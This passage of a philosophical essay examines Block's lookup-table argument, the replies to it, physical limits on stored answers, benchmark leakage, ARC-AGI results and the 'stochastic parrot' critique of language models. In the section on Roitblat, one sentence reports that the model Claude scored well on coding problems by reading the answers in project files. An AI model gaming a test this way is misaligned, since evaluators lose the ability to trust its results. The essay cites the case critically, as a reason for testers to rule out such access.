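Block considers a related complaint, that it is chauvinistic to demand that other systems resemble people scientifically. He denies demanding this. His objection is that the machine lacks a certain "richness" of processing, not that it differs from people. This richness may have something to do with applying general principles of learning and problem-solving. He admits he can't say much more about it, but he doesn't think he has to. If a definition of life implied that paper clips were alive, anyone could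 reject it without having a better one.

He is right that a counterexample doesn't require a full theory, but it does require a case that both sides recognise. Almost everyone agrees that paper clips aren't alive. McDermott reports that almost everyone who hears the argument about the lookup-table machine accepts it, but some people who think behaviour is sufficient for intelligence do not.

Another critic might ask what Block would say if people turned out to work like his machine. Block compares this to asking an atheist what she would say if she turned out to be God. She can grant that she would then have to admit God existed, and still be an atheist. Block likewise grants that he might then have to call the machine intelligent, but he says psychology gives overwhelming evidence that people don't work that way.

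### Ben-Yami: the fault is in the behaviour

Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine has no intelligence, but he thinks this is because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. He concludes that the example supports a version of behaviourism, and he endorses Wittgenstein's view that, as far as psychology is concerned, "there may be chaos inside".

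All the machine's replies are sensible, but a behaviourist can count more than words as behaviour. They could include how someone's words connect with the rest of what they do. Block mentions a person who memorises replies in Chinese without understanding them. That person could keep up a typed conversation, but wouldn't know what to do if someone asked him in Chinese to shut the window. A behaviourist could say that not understanding Chinese consists of failures like this, and that nobody has to look inside his head to discover them.

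Block replies to this version that a table could control a robot's whole body, because an intelligent being could have senses that register only finitely many inputs. He imagines Martians whose eyes send the brain pictures made of black and white dots, like those in a newspaper. There are finitely many such pictures, and so finitely many sequences of them in a given time. Programmers could in principle store a suitable movement for each sequence, so the robot would shut the window when asked.

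We could also count reciting and conversing as different behaviours, even when the words are identical. An actor who says "I'm freezing" on stage isn't complaining about the temperature. On this view, the machine recites its programmers' lines and never takes part in a conversation. The chess story gives this some support, because anyone could expose Jones by looking at the other board, without knowing anything about the processes in his brain.

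Block's robot example doesn't answer this version, since the robot could be reciting too. Block could reply that reciting and conversing differ in how the words are produced. Nothing the machine prints, or would print, reveals this difference. A behaviourist who relies on it has therefore given up the claim that the capacity for sensible replies is enough for intelligence, and Block's argument against that claim succeeds.

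Psychologism is less secure, because if the machine's fault is that it repeats other people's words, then what matters is where the words came from, and a behaviourist can accept this and still ignore internal processing. Block's best response is that a table created by accident would repeat nobody's words and would still seem unintelligent. To resist this, a defender of the recitation view would have to explain what is wrong with the accidental table's behaviour or accept that the table is intelligent.

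### McDermott: the table might be a mind in another form

McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, challenges the second premise. He thinks people are too quick to assume the machine has no intelligence, because they haven't considered how such a table could come to exist.

McDermott first argues that the lookup table can't be the work of people writing down replies, even though Block describes it that way. If an actor playing Aunt Bertha answered the judge live, entering the actor in a test for computers would be cheating. Someone could instead hire one actor for each remark the judge might make next, record all their replies, and play back the one that fits. The judge would still be talking to actors, with a short delay. The actors could record replies two remarks ahead, then three, until they had recorded the whole hour in advance. McDermott finds no point in this series at which the judge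 stops talking to the actors, so he disqualifies the finished table as well.

Block would agree that the judge is encountering the intelligence of the people who wrote the replies, but he wouldn't accept that this disqualifies the table. The table has the capacity to reply, which is all that the definition he is attacking mentions. Excluding the table because of who wrote it adds a condition to that definition. In his online comments, NedBlock says that using intelligent people to store the replies is the idea, and that the resulting machine has "the intelligence of a juke-box".

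McDermott's more important argument describes a table that nobody wrote. He assumes that a computer program could model Aunt Bertha's mind accurately and have the beliefs and desires that she has, leaving aside whether it would be conscious. The program works in a loop. It reads a remark, uses its current beliefs to work out a reply, prints the reply and updates its beliefs. McDermott then proves that a series of automatic steps can turn this program into a lookup table without changing any of its replies. In outline, the steps are:

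1. Give the program a separate branch for each remark that the judge could make.
2. Work out in advance how the program would reply in each branch and what it would then believe, making any random choices now.
3. Repeat this for the judge's next remark in every branch, until each branch has used up the hour.
4. Discard the stored beliefs, because every reply that depended on them is already in place.

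The same procedure would turn the carrying program for two-digit sums into the stored table. Someone would run it on all 10,000 sums, keep the answers and throw away the rule. Programmers do something similar on a small scale when they use software to rewrite part of a program to run faster.

McDermott asks at what point the program stops being intelligent. Its replies never change, and no single step seems to remove a mind. He concludes that if the original program has mental states, the table does too, and that nobody can assume the table has none.

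McDermott also explains why people assume it. They picture a clerk who looks up answers without understanding them, like someone who can find a square root only by consulting a book. He calls this misplaced anthropomorphism, because it identifies the machine with one of its parts. A person has no memory of the signals that pass between regions of her brain, yet nobody concludes that she doesn't understand what she says. Similarly, the lookup procedure may understand nothing although the whole table does.

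### Whether Block can answer McDermott

Block's remark that the wit belongs to the programmers doesn't apply to this table. Any pun it prints came from the model of Aunt Bertha, not from a programmer, and McDermott assumes that the model is intelligent.

The objection about simplicity does apply. A table derived from a program works the same way as one that people wrote, and the two could even have identical entries. If looking up a reply is too simple to count as thinking in one case, it is too simple in the other. McDermott's question about where the intelligence disappears does not decisively answer this objection, because a man can go bald one hair at a time without the loss of any particular hair making him bald.

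The two ends of the series also differ in a definite way. McDermott quotes the philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson, who say that the machine's earlier states play the wrong kind of role in causing its later ones. If someone changed the original program's belief about the judge's name from Pradeep to Fred halfway through a conversation, every later reply that used the name would change. The table has no such belief, and changing one entry would change only one reply.

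McDermott considers this a difference of detail. The machine's position in the tree carries the same information as the belief did, since every reply further down that branch treats the judge as Pradeep. He therefore thinks it makes sense to say the table remembers the name whenever its position corresponds to a state in which the original program would remember it.

Another difficulty is that he calls the steps for making the table "perfectly mindless", though they include working out how the model would respond to every possible remark. If the model thinks when it works out a reply during a conversation, it is hard to see why the same calculation involves no thinking when a computer does it beforehand. The finished table would then be a recording of the model's thoughts, just as the table he disqualified was a recording of the actors'.

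Block could also question whether the original program was intelligent. He describes a robot whose computer uses a theory of someone's psychology to deduce what that person would say. To make readers doubt that the robot is thinking, he replaces the computer with a tiny person who knows only Chinese and has a manual in Chinese describing how the imitated person's mind works. When someone asks the robot to name its favourite philosopher, the tiny person deduces that the answer would be the sound "Heraclitus" and makes the robot produce it, without understanding the question or the answer. Block calls such devices "arguably" unintelligent and admits that his case is incomplete.

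He does think some systems that manipulate symbols are intelligent, but not the one with the manual, because its states don't affect one another the way a person's mental states do. This is close to Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson's objection, and it is probably his best reply to McDermott, because it lets him accept that an accurate model of Aunt Bertha could think while denying that the table does.

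McDermott has still shown that the second premise needs an argument. The remaining dispute is over whether a system must do some thinking when it answers, or whether all the thinking can happen beforehand. Block's examples make the first view attractive, but the second is not obviously wrong.

McDermott's case also assumes that a program can model a mind. He grants that people who reject this won't be convinced, but says they don't need the lookup table because they already think no program is intelligent.

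### Accepting that the table has a mind

Some philosophers would call the table intelligent whether or not it came from a model of a mind. Pelczar's *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition* defends a version of *input-output functionalism*, the view that a system has the same mental properties as a person if its outputs depend on its inputs in the same way as those of the person's brain.

He illustrates the view with a spreadsheet version of Blockhead. Surgeons remove someone's brain and connect the body by radio to a computer that runs a huge set of spreadsheets. The computer finds the body's current sensory input in the first column. The second column gives the signal to send to the muscles, and the third gives the number of the sheet to open next. The body goes on behaving exactly as before, so according to input-output functionalists, this system has a mind.

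Pelczar holds that cognitive properties, such as believing that voles are mammals, are properties of how a brain's outputs depend on its inputs. He treats conscious experience separately and claims only that the laws of nature connect it to such properties.

Block's argument can't refute someone who holds this view, because it starts by assuming that the table has no mind. But it does show that they have to accept that a system can believe things and reason about them even though all it ever does is find a matching entry and open the next sheet. Most people find this very hard to believe. But nobody has experience of machines like this, and McDermott suggests that they may be too large for anyone to imagine properly, so intuitions about them deserve less trust than intuitions about familiar objects such as paper clips.

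### What the argument leaves open

Even if Block is right about the table, it doesn't follow that an intelligent system has to work like a human being. He imagines that people meet Martians whose behaviour is indistinguishable from theirs. The two species trade, enjoy each other's films and write for each other's journals. Then their psychologists discover that human and Martian minds work very differently. Human minds might, for example, draw inferences directly from sentences in ordinary language, while Martian minds first translate them into a logical notation that makes the inferences easier.

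Block says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to decide that the Martians weren't intelligent after all. Psychologism requires only that at least one kind of processing can't produce intelligent behaviour. It allows many kinds that can, and Block doubts that they share much beyond a minimal richness. So the argument can't settle whether a language model is intelligent unless someone also shows that the model works like the table.

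The lookup table example also doesn't support the idea that a mind has to be biological. Pelczar places Block at the most demanding end of views on what a mind requires, and quotes a 2022 post in which Block stressed that the only systems known to be sentient run on electrical and chemical signals. But that post is about sentience, which Block distinguishes from intelligence.

Searle's Chinese room argument, from 1980, is meant to apply to all computer programs, whereas Block objects to one very simple kind and allows that others might be intelligent. The person in Searle's room follows a program without understanding Chinese. That program can be a list of stored conversations or something far more sophisticated, because Searle wants to show that running a program is never enough for understanding. If he is right, the lookup table fails to understand for the same reason as every other program,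 not because it is simple.

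## Whether a table of stored answers could exist, and why that matters

Nobody could build Block's lookup-table machine, but language models exist, and someone might suspect that they work in much the same way. Knowing how much storage a table of replies would need helps us judge that suspicion.

Block starts from an estimate by the psychologist George Miller and his colleagues that there are about 10^30 grammatical twenty-word English sentences. He supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10^15 of these make sense, and that an hour's test contains 100 sentences. Each of the 100 positions could hold any of the 10^15 sentences, so there are (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe.

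The tree version stores only one reply to each thing the judge could say, so only the judge's 50 sentences vary. It still needs about (10^15)^50 = 10^750 replies.

A language model with a trillion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, takes up 1.6 × 10^13 bits, or two terabytes. On Block's figures, the judge has about 60 possible opening sentences for every bit in that model. The model therefore isn't Block's machine, because it couldn't store a separate reply to each opening sentence, let alone to everything that might follow. It could still store replies to common remarks and handle the rest with crude rules, as ELIZA did with keywords, since one stock reply can serve for millions of different remarks.

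Block suggests similar ways to shrink his machine. The programmers could limit the test to Basic English, which has 850 words. They could aim to imitate an ordinary person, who gets bored, misreads questions and complains about the test. They could also combine a small tree with ELIZA's tricks. He admits that these measures only postpone the point at which the table becomes too big.

### Sums too long to look up

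Conversations are hard to count because nobody can say exactly which sentences make sense. In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, Levesque (2009) uses sums instead. He imagines a room containing a book and a person who can't add. People outside pass in lists of twenty ten-digit numbers, and the person inside has to pass back the total of each list.

In one version, the book has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on for twenty levels. The person turns to the chapter for the first number, then the section for the second, and after the twentieth number finds the total printed on the page. Levesque takes it as uncontroversial that this person isn't adding, just as he wouldn't be if he phoned a friend for the answer.

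But this book would need 10^200 entries. Levesque assumes the universe has about 10^100 atoms, so every atom would have to store 10^100 entries. A partial book wouldn't help. Levesque estimates that no one could build a book with more than about 10^20 entries, and the chance that it contained a random list would be 1 in 10^180.

A different book, only a few pages long, can be used for the same task. It contains a ten-by-ten grid of single-digit sums, with instructions for working through the columns from the right and carrying. The person using it doesn't have to know that the symbols are numbers. Levesque claims that anyone who memorises this book has learned to add, and most people would agree, since they learned a similar method at school.

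Levesque doesn't think the size of the grid matters. Someone with a device that stored all 10^20 sums of two ten-digit numbers could use it to work through the list one number at a time, and he would say this person is adding too. The same procedure would extend to longer lists and longer numbers. But if the task were only to add two ten-digit numbers, a single lookup would be enough, and he wouldn't call that adding.

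Levesque concludes that nobody can fake the long sums. Without a stored total, the only way to get the right answer is to split the numbers into parts, work on the parts and combine the results. He thinks any general procedure that does this is addition. He is arguing against Searle, who said he could memorise the Chinese room's program and still not understand Chinese. Levesque asks why a long, unrestricted conversation in Chinese should be easier to fake than a sum.

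One answer is that a list of numbers has only one correct total, while a remark has many acceptable replies. "Why do you ask?" is a tolerable response to thousands of questions, so a program could fake much of a conversation without telling most remarks apart. Another is that a pocket calculator really adds, but most people wouldn't say it thinks. Levesque's argument rules out looking up the answer, but it leaves open whether the procedure used instead amounts to intelligence.

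### What a judge can conclude from a sample

A judge sees only a few of the replies a machine would give. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, argues that a few can be enough. In computer science, an *interactive proof* is a procedure in which one party convinces another of something by answering partly random questions.

Suppose Peter claims that two large networks of dots and lines are different, meaning that no rearrangement of the dots turns one into the other. Victoria can't check this herself. She secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the networks, shuffles its dots, and asks Peter which network she started with. If the networks are different, Peter can work it out. If they are the same, the shuffled copy matches both and he can only guess, so he has a 50% chance of answering correctly once and about a one-in-a-million chance of answering correctly twenty times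 in a row. Victoria never gets a proof in the ordinary sense, but she can make the chance of error as small as she likes by repeating the test.

Shieber treats the Turing test in a similar way. Suppose a machine counts as having a general capacity for conversation if it would respond sensibly to at least half of all possible sequences of remarks. A judge picks *k* sequences at random and passes the machine if it responds sensibly to more than three-quarters of them. The chance that a machine without the capacity passes is then less than:

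e^(−k/16)

For 100 sequences this is about 1 in 500, and for 1,000 it is about 1 in 10^27. The test would therefore expose a machine that typed at random and happened to make sense once. The two thresholds could have other values, as long as there is a gap between them.

The formula assumes that the judge is equally likely to choose any possible sequence of remarks, which isn't true of human judges. Most of the interrogators in Jones and Bergen's games made small talk, and even a thousand such chats are poor evidence of how a machine would handle questions about tax law. Shieber notes that judges can choose each test based on earlier ones, which can in theory reduce the error much further. A skilled judge may well do this, but the formula then no longer gives the odds.

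### How long a table could keep talking

The sampling argument also affects how much a table has to store. A thousand stored conversations would be enough if the programmers knew which thousand the judge would choose. Since they don't know, the table has to contain half of all possible conversations to succeed on half of them. That number doubles with each extra bit of conversation, so doubling the storage lengthens the longest test the table can pass by only one bit.

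Shieber uses this to calculate the longest test that any table in the universe could pass:

1. Physics suggests that a bit needs a space at least 10^-35 metres across, which allows 10^105 bits per cubic metre.
2. The part of the universe that could have affected a machine here is at most 10^79 cubic metres, given that the universe is about 15 billion years old. This allows 10^184 bits, which Shieber generously rounds up to 10^200.
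3. A table with 10^200 bits can cover conversations of up to log2(10^200) bits, or about 670.
4. Ordinary English carries about one bit per character, or five per word, so 670 bits is about 140 words. At 200 words a minute, the conversation lasts less than a minute.

The result barely depends on the exact figures. If the universe could store 10^1200 bits, the limit would still be about 800 words, or four minutes. Block's guess of 10^15 meaningful sentences implies 2.5 bits per word instead of five, which would double Shieber's limit to almost a minute and a half. By Shieber's arithmetic, a two-terabyte table, the size of the trillion-parameter model, would cover only about nine words.

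*There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) removes the assumption about the age of the universe by accounting for how long signals take to travel. By its updated figures, a store as big as the universe could hold a table for a 36.6-second test, but almost all of that store would be too far away for a signal to arrive during the test. Only storage within about 37 light-seconds would be usable, and a table that size would cover a test of 27.2 seconds. The shorter test reduces the usable distance again, and after a few repetitions of the calculation the answer settles at 27.1 seconds.

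| Storage available to the table | Longest conversation |
|---|---|
| The whole universe, ignoring signal time | 36.6 seconds |
| Everything close enough for a signal to arrive in time | 27.1 seconds |
| The same, if a region's surface area limits what it can store | about 18 seconds |
| A sphere one mile in radius, with a terabit per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

The third row relies on work in quantum gravity, which suggests that the amount of information a region can hold depends on its surface area, not its volume. In a blog post, *…“blockhead” argument…*, Shieber summarises his result as "no more than a few seconds" and says he assumes only the laws of physics. Only the last row comes to a few seconds, and it assumes a particular storage density as well as the laws of physics. But even 27 seconds is too short for a serious test.

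### Why Block doesn't need a real machine

Block had already answered the objection about size in 1981. He was attacking a definition, so a merely possible machine is enough for a counterexample, and Shieber agrees with him on this.

A behaviourist could retreat to the claim that the link between sensible replies and intelligence is a law of psychology. A machine that answers from stored conversations would then be no exception to the law if it can't exist. Block replies that it is physics, not psychology, that rules out the machine. He imagines a world where matter is infinitely divisible, so that all the stored conversations fit into a space the size of a human head. People there could have exactly the same psychology as people here, and the machine would still talk sensibly without thinking. This reply assumes that the machine doesn't think, so it won't persuade anyone who sides with McDermott.

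Block also suggested that matter might be infinitely divisible, which would make his machine physically possible. Shieber answers that the surface-area limit holds no matter how finely matter can be divided.

### Adding efficiency to the definition

Someone who still wants to define intelligence could include the size problem in the definition, as Daniel Dennett suggested to Block at a conference in 1978. Intelligence would then be the capacity to respond sensibly in a way that averts an exponential explosion, in which one extra step might take ten times as much computing, two extra steps a hundred times as much, and so on. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of AI, similarly thought that the task of intelligence was to avert "exponential explosion of search".

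Block points out that this already concedes psychologism, because it places a condition on what happens inside the system. He also presents a dilemma about the word "averts":

- If it means postponing the explosion for long enough, his machine might count as intelligent, because programmers might shrink the table enough to get through a reasonable test.
- If it means avoiding the explosion altogether, people might not count as intelligent. Human thinking may rely on methods that would explode on long problems and work only because most problems are short.

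Shieber's version of the condition seems to avoid the dilemma. He observes that storage, rather than search, grows exponentially with conversation length in Block's machine, and he requires a system to handle conversations at least as long as the logarithm of its own storage capacity. A person can easily exceed this length, but a table can't. A brain that stored 10^15 bits, for example, would have to handle conversations of only about 50 bits, or ten words, and could meet the condition even if its methods would fail on some enormous problem.

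Block also calls the efficiency condition ad hoc. Shieber replies that it excludes memorised answers, and that the table seemed unintelligent because it relied on them. But the condition is still about the inside of the system, so Block wins the argument about psychologism. Shieber argues that a behavioural test can reveal whether a system meets the condition, given the physical limits on storage.

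To show that the efficiency condition isn't enough, Block describes a computer that simulates every particle in someone's body. It starts with the position, velocity and charge of each particle, and Block assumes Newtonian physics for simplicity. When a question appears on the person's screen, the computer works out how the light would affect the particles in their body and, eventually, how their fingers would move on the keyboard. It could control a robot that behaved exactly as the person would. Simulating another hour means solving the same equations again, so the resources required need not grow exponentially. Block thinks the computer isn't intelligent, because when it imitates someone doing philosophy, it is only calculating where particles go.

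This example is much less convincing than the table. Everything that happens in the person's brain has a counterpart in the simulation, and these counterparts depend on one another as the original events do. Elsewhere Block himself uses this kind of match to distinguish symbol-manipulating systems that think from those that don't. According to Shieber, Block told him in 2002 that his own related claim about the robot that simulates someone's psychology went too far. Anyone who thinks the simulator is intelligent can keep the amended definition but can no longer call it behaviourist.

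### Near-conclusive evidence

Sensible replies can be near-conclusive evidence of intelligence without defining it. The strength of the evidence depends on what else could have produced the replies. A system that gives good answers to unpredictable questions for several minutes is almost certainly not a lookup table. Shieber thinks this answers Block's objection to the Turing test, but he leaves open that a different objection might succeed.

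The storage limits don't rule out a program like ELIZA, which needs hardly any storage. A judge can easily expose ELIZA by asking questions its rules handle badly, but this gets harder as a system answers more kinds of difficult questions correctly. Someone who thinks a language model is just a much better ELIZA should be able to say which questions would expose the model, or find the crude rules inside it.

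In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus rejects Chen and colleagues' argument from performance. He says that even impressive results on individual tasks are not sufficient evidence of general intelligence, and that many of these tasks are well known. The second objection is serious, because a good result is much weaker evidence if the system has encountered the question before.

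### Questions outside the test, and questions that leak

The stored table of two-digit sums would pass any test of two-digit sums, even one that included all 10,000. If a tester instead chose numbers at random from 0 to 999, the table would contain only 1% of the million possible sums. It would probably fail on the first question, and its chance of getting three questions right in a row would be one in a million.

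A test can give strong evidence about how a system would answer questions that weren't on it, provided they come from the same range that the tester sampled at random. A perfect score is much weaker evidence about questions outside that range.

Leaked questions can make a score misleading even within the range. Victoria's method works only if she keeps her coin toss secret. If Peter sees the coin, he can get through every round without knowing anything about the networks. Shieber compares this to a "cooked demo", in which the presenter asks only questions that the program can already handle, so the audience learns nothing about how it would handle others.

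Something similar happens when a model's training text includes a test's questions and answers. Suppose the model memorised the answers to 60 of 100 questions and can solve 30% of such questions without having seen the answers. It will get those 60 right and 12 of the other 40, so it will score 72%, more than twice its real ability.

The arguments about storage don't rule out memorisation when test questions have leaked. At Shieber's five bits per word, twenty-word answers to a thousand questions take about 100,000 bits, and the trillion-parameter model has 160 million times as many. A leak doesn't prove that the model memorised anything, since it might have solved the questions anyway. Testers can check by writing new questions of the same kind and difficulty and seeing whether the score drops.

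### Intelligence as learning efficiently

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, meaning how much skill a system gains from a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. He doesn't treat skill itself as intelligence, because a developer can give a system almost any single skill by building in enough knowledge or providing enough practice.

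Chollet's definition makes a system's history relevant. Two systems could have the same input-output function today, yet one could count as less intelligent because it needed a thousand times as many examples to learn it. The definition concerns how much the system had to learn from, and doesn't imply that learning by predicting text is worse than learning by reward.

The ARC-AGI tests grew out of Chollet's approach. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes ARC-AGI-3 as a test of whether AI systems can adapt to new interactive environments. The environments are two-dimensional puzzle games, and a player has to discover how each one works by playing it.

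*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize on 3 September 2026, reported that the model scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's Semi-Private set of tasks, at a cost of $26,000. The model used ARC Prize's Standard harness, software that connects it to the games and lets it keep notes of its own choosing as it plays. EconoTimes (2026) adds that this run used maximum reasoning effort, and that the model scored 99.9% with a different harness, the Provider Adapter, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory.

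OpenAI had already found that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored three times as high when it could retain its previous reasoning and compress a long history into a shorter one (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). With these memory settings, it solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

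It is debatable which set-up is fairer. People remember what they tried a minute ago, so it seems reasonable to let a model do the same, but a harness with one company's own features makes it harder to compare that company's model with others. Neither score directly measures what Chollet defined. ARC Prize treats cost per task as a measure of efficiency, but that cost covers only running the model, not the text and practice that went into training it.

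A test of learning is still a test of behaviour. A table that stored a good move for every possible sequence of screens would appear to learn each game. But nobody could build a table that large, or prepare a smaller one for games they had never seen, so success at unfamiliar games is good evidence that a system really learns them.

Chen and colleagues don't think inefficient learning counts against language models, because a slow learner can become as skilled as a fast one. A pianist who took twenty years to reach a standard can now play as well as one who reached it in five. This is a good reply about skills a system already has, but it is less convincing about general intelligence, which includes coping with tasks that nobody prepared the system for. If a model needed millions of examples for each new task, its slowness would limit what it can do now. But if it can pick up a new game while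 playing it, the amount of text it needed in training is a much weaker objection.

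## The argument that a next-token predictor cannot be intelligent

Chollet's definition counts against a system that needs an enormous amount of text to learn anything. Many critics of language models make a more basic objection, which would apply however quickly a model learned. They say that it only predicts the next token. Written out, the argument is:

1. Developers trained the system to predict the next token.
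2. All a system does is what its developers trained it to do.
3. Predicting tokens is not thinking.
4. So the system does not think, and it is not intelligent.

The argument works only if "predicting tokens" means the same thing throughout, but the phrase can describe either an output or a way of producing it. Suppose a chess player covers the rest of a printed game and guesses each move before she uncovers it. Her outputs are predictions of text, but she makes them by thinking about the position.

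A language model predicts tokens in the output sense, because it always gives probabilities for the next one. But the third premise is doubtful in that sense, since the chess player predicts by thinking. If "predicting tokens" means choosing words by how often they follow other words, the third premise is more plausible, but then someone has to show that models work this way.

### What the critics have in mind

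The best-known version comes from Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They argue that a language pairs forms, such as written words, with meanings, and that the training text contains only the forms. When people talk, they also try to communicate something and keep track of what the listener believes, and a model isn't trained to do either. They conclude that a model stitches together sequences of words from its training text "without any reference to meaning". They call it a stochastic parrot, where "stochastic" means working by probabilities.

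They also explain why readers get a different impression. Readers form a picture of a writer even when they know nothing about that person, and they do the same when a text has no writer, so they supply some of the coherence they find. The paper also gives experimental evidence that language models of the time did well on tests of understanding partly by using accidental cues in the questions. Researchers showed this by removing the cues.

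"Stitching" is a fair description of older systems. *N-gram* models predicted each word from the few words before it, usually five or fewer, by counting which words had followed them. Counting fails for long passages because almost every passage of a hundred words is new. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) quotes Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who built simple approximations to English in 1948 and found that the labour "becomes enormous at the next stage". A model that continues long, unfamiliar passages sensibly must be doing something other than looking up counts for the whole passage.

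The parrot claim also combines two separate ideas, that a model has no access to meaning and that it only recombines old text. The small networks that Quirke, Neo and Barez trained on strings of digits learned to carry when adding. They presumably have no access to what numbers mean, but they don't just recombine old sums. So a system can learn a general procedure from form alone, and a critic who is right that a model lacks access to meaning still needs separate evidence that it only recombines text.

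Some computer scientists prefer a more cautious version of the argument, which applies only to the bare model, without the software that turns it into an assistant. Someone who gives a bare model "The capital of Australia is" is in effect asking which words usually come next in text like this. "Canberra" is a good answer, and "221B Baker Street" is an equally good continuation of "Sherlock Holmes lived at", although Holmes never existed. The bare model can't check either sentence against the world, so on this view it doesn't believe anything. A larger system might have beliefs if it could look for evidence and correct itself.

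This is a good reason to be careful with the word "believes", but a weaker reason to deny that a model reasons, because some reasoning, such as solving a sudoku, can be done without contact with the world.

### Roitblat on tokens and truth

In *Language Models are not Intelligence Models*, Roitblat compares language models to behaviourist psychology, which explained speech as a set of learned responses to stimuli. To a behaviourist, a visitor says "Dutch" in front of a painting because someone once rewarded that word in a similar situation. Roitblat thinks a language model likewise learns which token to give in which context, and records nothing about a token except its probability. A proposition such as "The sky is purple" can be true or false, but the token "purple" can't, so he concludes that a model can't represent truth, or distinguish a fact from something hypothetical or forbidden.

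The output does consist of one probability per token, but Roitblat's conclusion is about what happens before the output. Sentences consist of letters and people's beliefs depend on brain cells, even though no single letter or firing of a brain cell can be true or false. Researchers have to look inside a model to find out whether anything there keeps track of truth. Roitblat also says that a model has to learn each pairing of context and token independently. The addition networks are a counterexample, because they could answer sums that weren't in their training data.

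Roitblat lists reasoning about imaginary situations among the abilities a mind requires, and one of his readers tested Google's Gemini Flash on it. The reader asked whether "Blood Moon" would still be a good name for the moon during an eclipse if blood were blue and the atmosphere scattered long wavelengths more than short ones. The answer is yes, because the light reaching the moon would then be mostly blue. Gemini got this right and, according to the reader, explained it correctly. The reader admits that the question might already have been published. Roitblat allows that memorised patterns could imitate this ability, and thinks it would take careful experiments to tell the difference. One answer isn't conclusive, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that a model cannot represent a hypothetical.

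Roitblat also argues that inferring intelligence from test results commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Intelligent systems tend to pass tests of intelligence, but it doesn't follow that a system that passes is intelligent. He cites a report that the model Claude did well on some coding problems because it read the answers in the project's files. He is right that a test result can't prove intelligence. But doctors infer diseases from symptoms in the same way, and the inference is reasonable when they have ruled out the likely alternatives. Testers should likewise rule out alternatives such as access to the answers.

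### Training that goes beyond prediction

In *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (The Argument, 2026), Kelsey Piper challenges the first premise. Predicting internet text is only one stage of training for current assistants. She says the term "stochastic parrot" referred to models from a time when developers had barely begun to train them beyond that stage.

Critics can reply that a model still outputs probabilities for the next token after post-training, only with different values. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) accepts that the phrase "just next-token predictors" is true in this sense, but points out that it leaves out the rest of the system. Suppose a model writes a command to search a folder. Other software runs the command and adds the results to the text, and the model continues from there, perhaps with another command. The model predicts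 tokens at each step, and together the steps find a file. Anyone who wants to know what the system can do has to consider the software and tools as well as the training objective.

The first premise is therefore false of current assistants if it means that they were trained only to predict the next token. But this doesn't fully answer the argument, because it leaves open whether a base model could be intelligent. Someone who gives only this answer may seem to agree that all the intelligence would have to come from post-training. The other two premises have problems even for a base model.

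### Evolution, brains and training

In the Astral Codex Ten post *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander argues that critics who rely on the second premise confuse the process that shaped a system with what the system does. Evolution shaped people to survive and reproduce, but someone working on a maths problem is thinking about maths, not about sex or how the right answer will lead to good grades, a good job and eventually children. A monk can even use a brain shaped for reproduction to choose celibacy.

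Alexander distinguishes several levels, on which people and language models roughly correspond.

| Level | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Outer process | Evolution favours survival and reproduction | Companies design models for profit |
| Learning process | The brain learns to predict what it will sense next | The model learns to predict the next token |
| What learning produces | Knowledge and methods, such as carrying the 1 | Probably also knowledge and methods |
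| Lowest-level code | Strange patterns of brain activity, such as those that track location | Strange patterns of numbers, such as those that track the position in a line of text |

The second row relies on *predictive coding*, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and adjusts its connections to predict better. Knowing that tigers pounce helps someone who meets a tiger predict what she is about to see and hear, so a brain that learns to predict will learn facts about tigers. A child can predict the teacher's next word after "three plus three is" by learning to add. Alexander thinks that training on text similarly produces a model of the world, and that a network can use this model without containing anything like the thought "what will the next token be?"

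He admits that the popular comparison with evolution mixes two levels. Evolution corresponds to the companies, while next-token prediction corresponds to the brain's prediction of sensory input. He also says the second match is very close but not exact.

The two columns differ in other ways. A child can push a cup off a table to see what happens, but the text in a training set stays the same whatever the model predicts. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten points out that people don't only predict their next words but also evaluate them before speaking. Evolution also shapes people's thoughts less directly than training shapes a model. It acts on genes, and people learn most of what they know during their lives, whereas training adjusts a model's weights in response to its prediction errors. It would be reasonable to expect the training objective to affect a model more than reproduction affects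 how someone does arithmetic.

But the second premise is a general rule, so one exception refutes it. People are an exception even if predictive coding is wrong about the brain, because evolution shaped them to reproduce and they do much else. A critic could limit the rule to neural networks, but would then need evidence about neural networks. As another commenter on Astral Codex Ten observes, Alexander's post only removes one reason for denying that models think.

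### When predicting a text is harder than writing it

Predicting a text can be harder than writing it, as Yudkowsky (2023) points out in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. The third premise is appealing partly because guessing the next word seems easy. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors, such as "8633, 89, 97". The writer can pick 89 and 97 and multiply them. The predictor has only 8633 to work from when it predicts 89, so it has to find the factors. A computer can do this easily for small numbers, but nobody knows a practical way to do it on an ordinary computer when the primes are many hundreds of digits long.

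Ordinary text can also be harder to predict than to write. A scientist writes down the result of an experiment after seeing it, while a predictor has to work it out from the description of the method. The predictor also has to anticipate which unplanned slips a particular writer will make. Yudkowsky compares it to an actress who plays an error-prone man by guessing his errors correctly, which doesn't make her error-prone. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* uses this kind of argument against the common belief that a model trained on human writing can't become much smarter than the smartest writers.

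*AI and humanity's long conversation* gives the example of a geometry passage with a missing token. The rest of the paragraph doesn't settle which point the writer means, so the reader has to follow more of the geometry to fill it in. The paper concludes that a system that is very good at next-token prediction "necessarily has some sort of understanding".

These examples show how much a perfect predictor would have to do, but a real model may not learn to do all of it, because it can fail at the hardest predictions and still have a low average loss.

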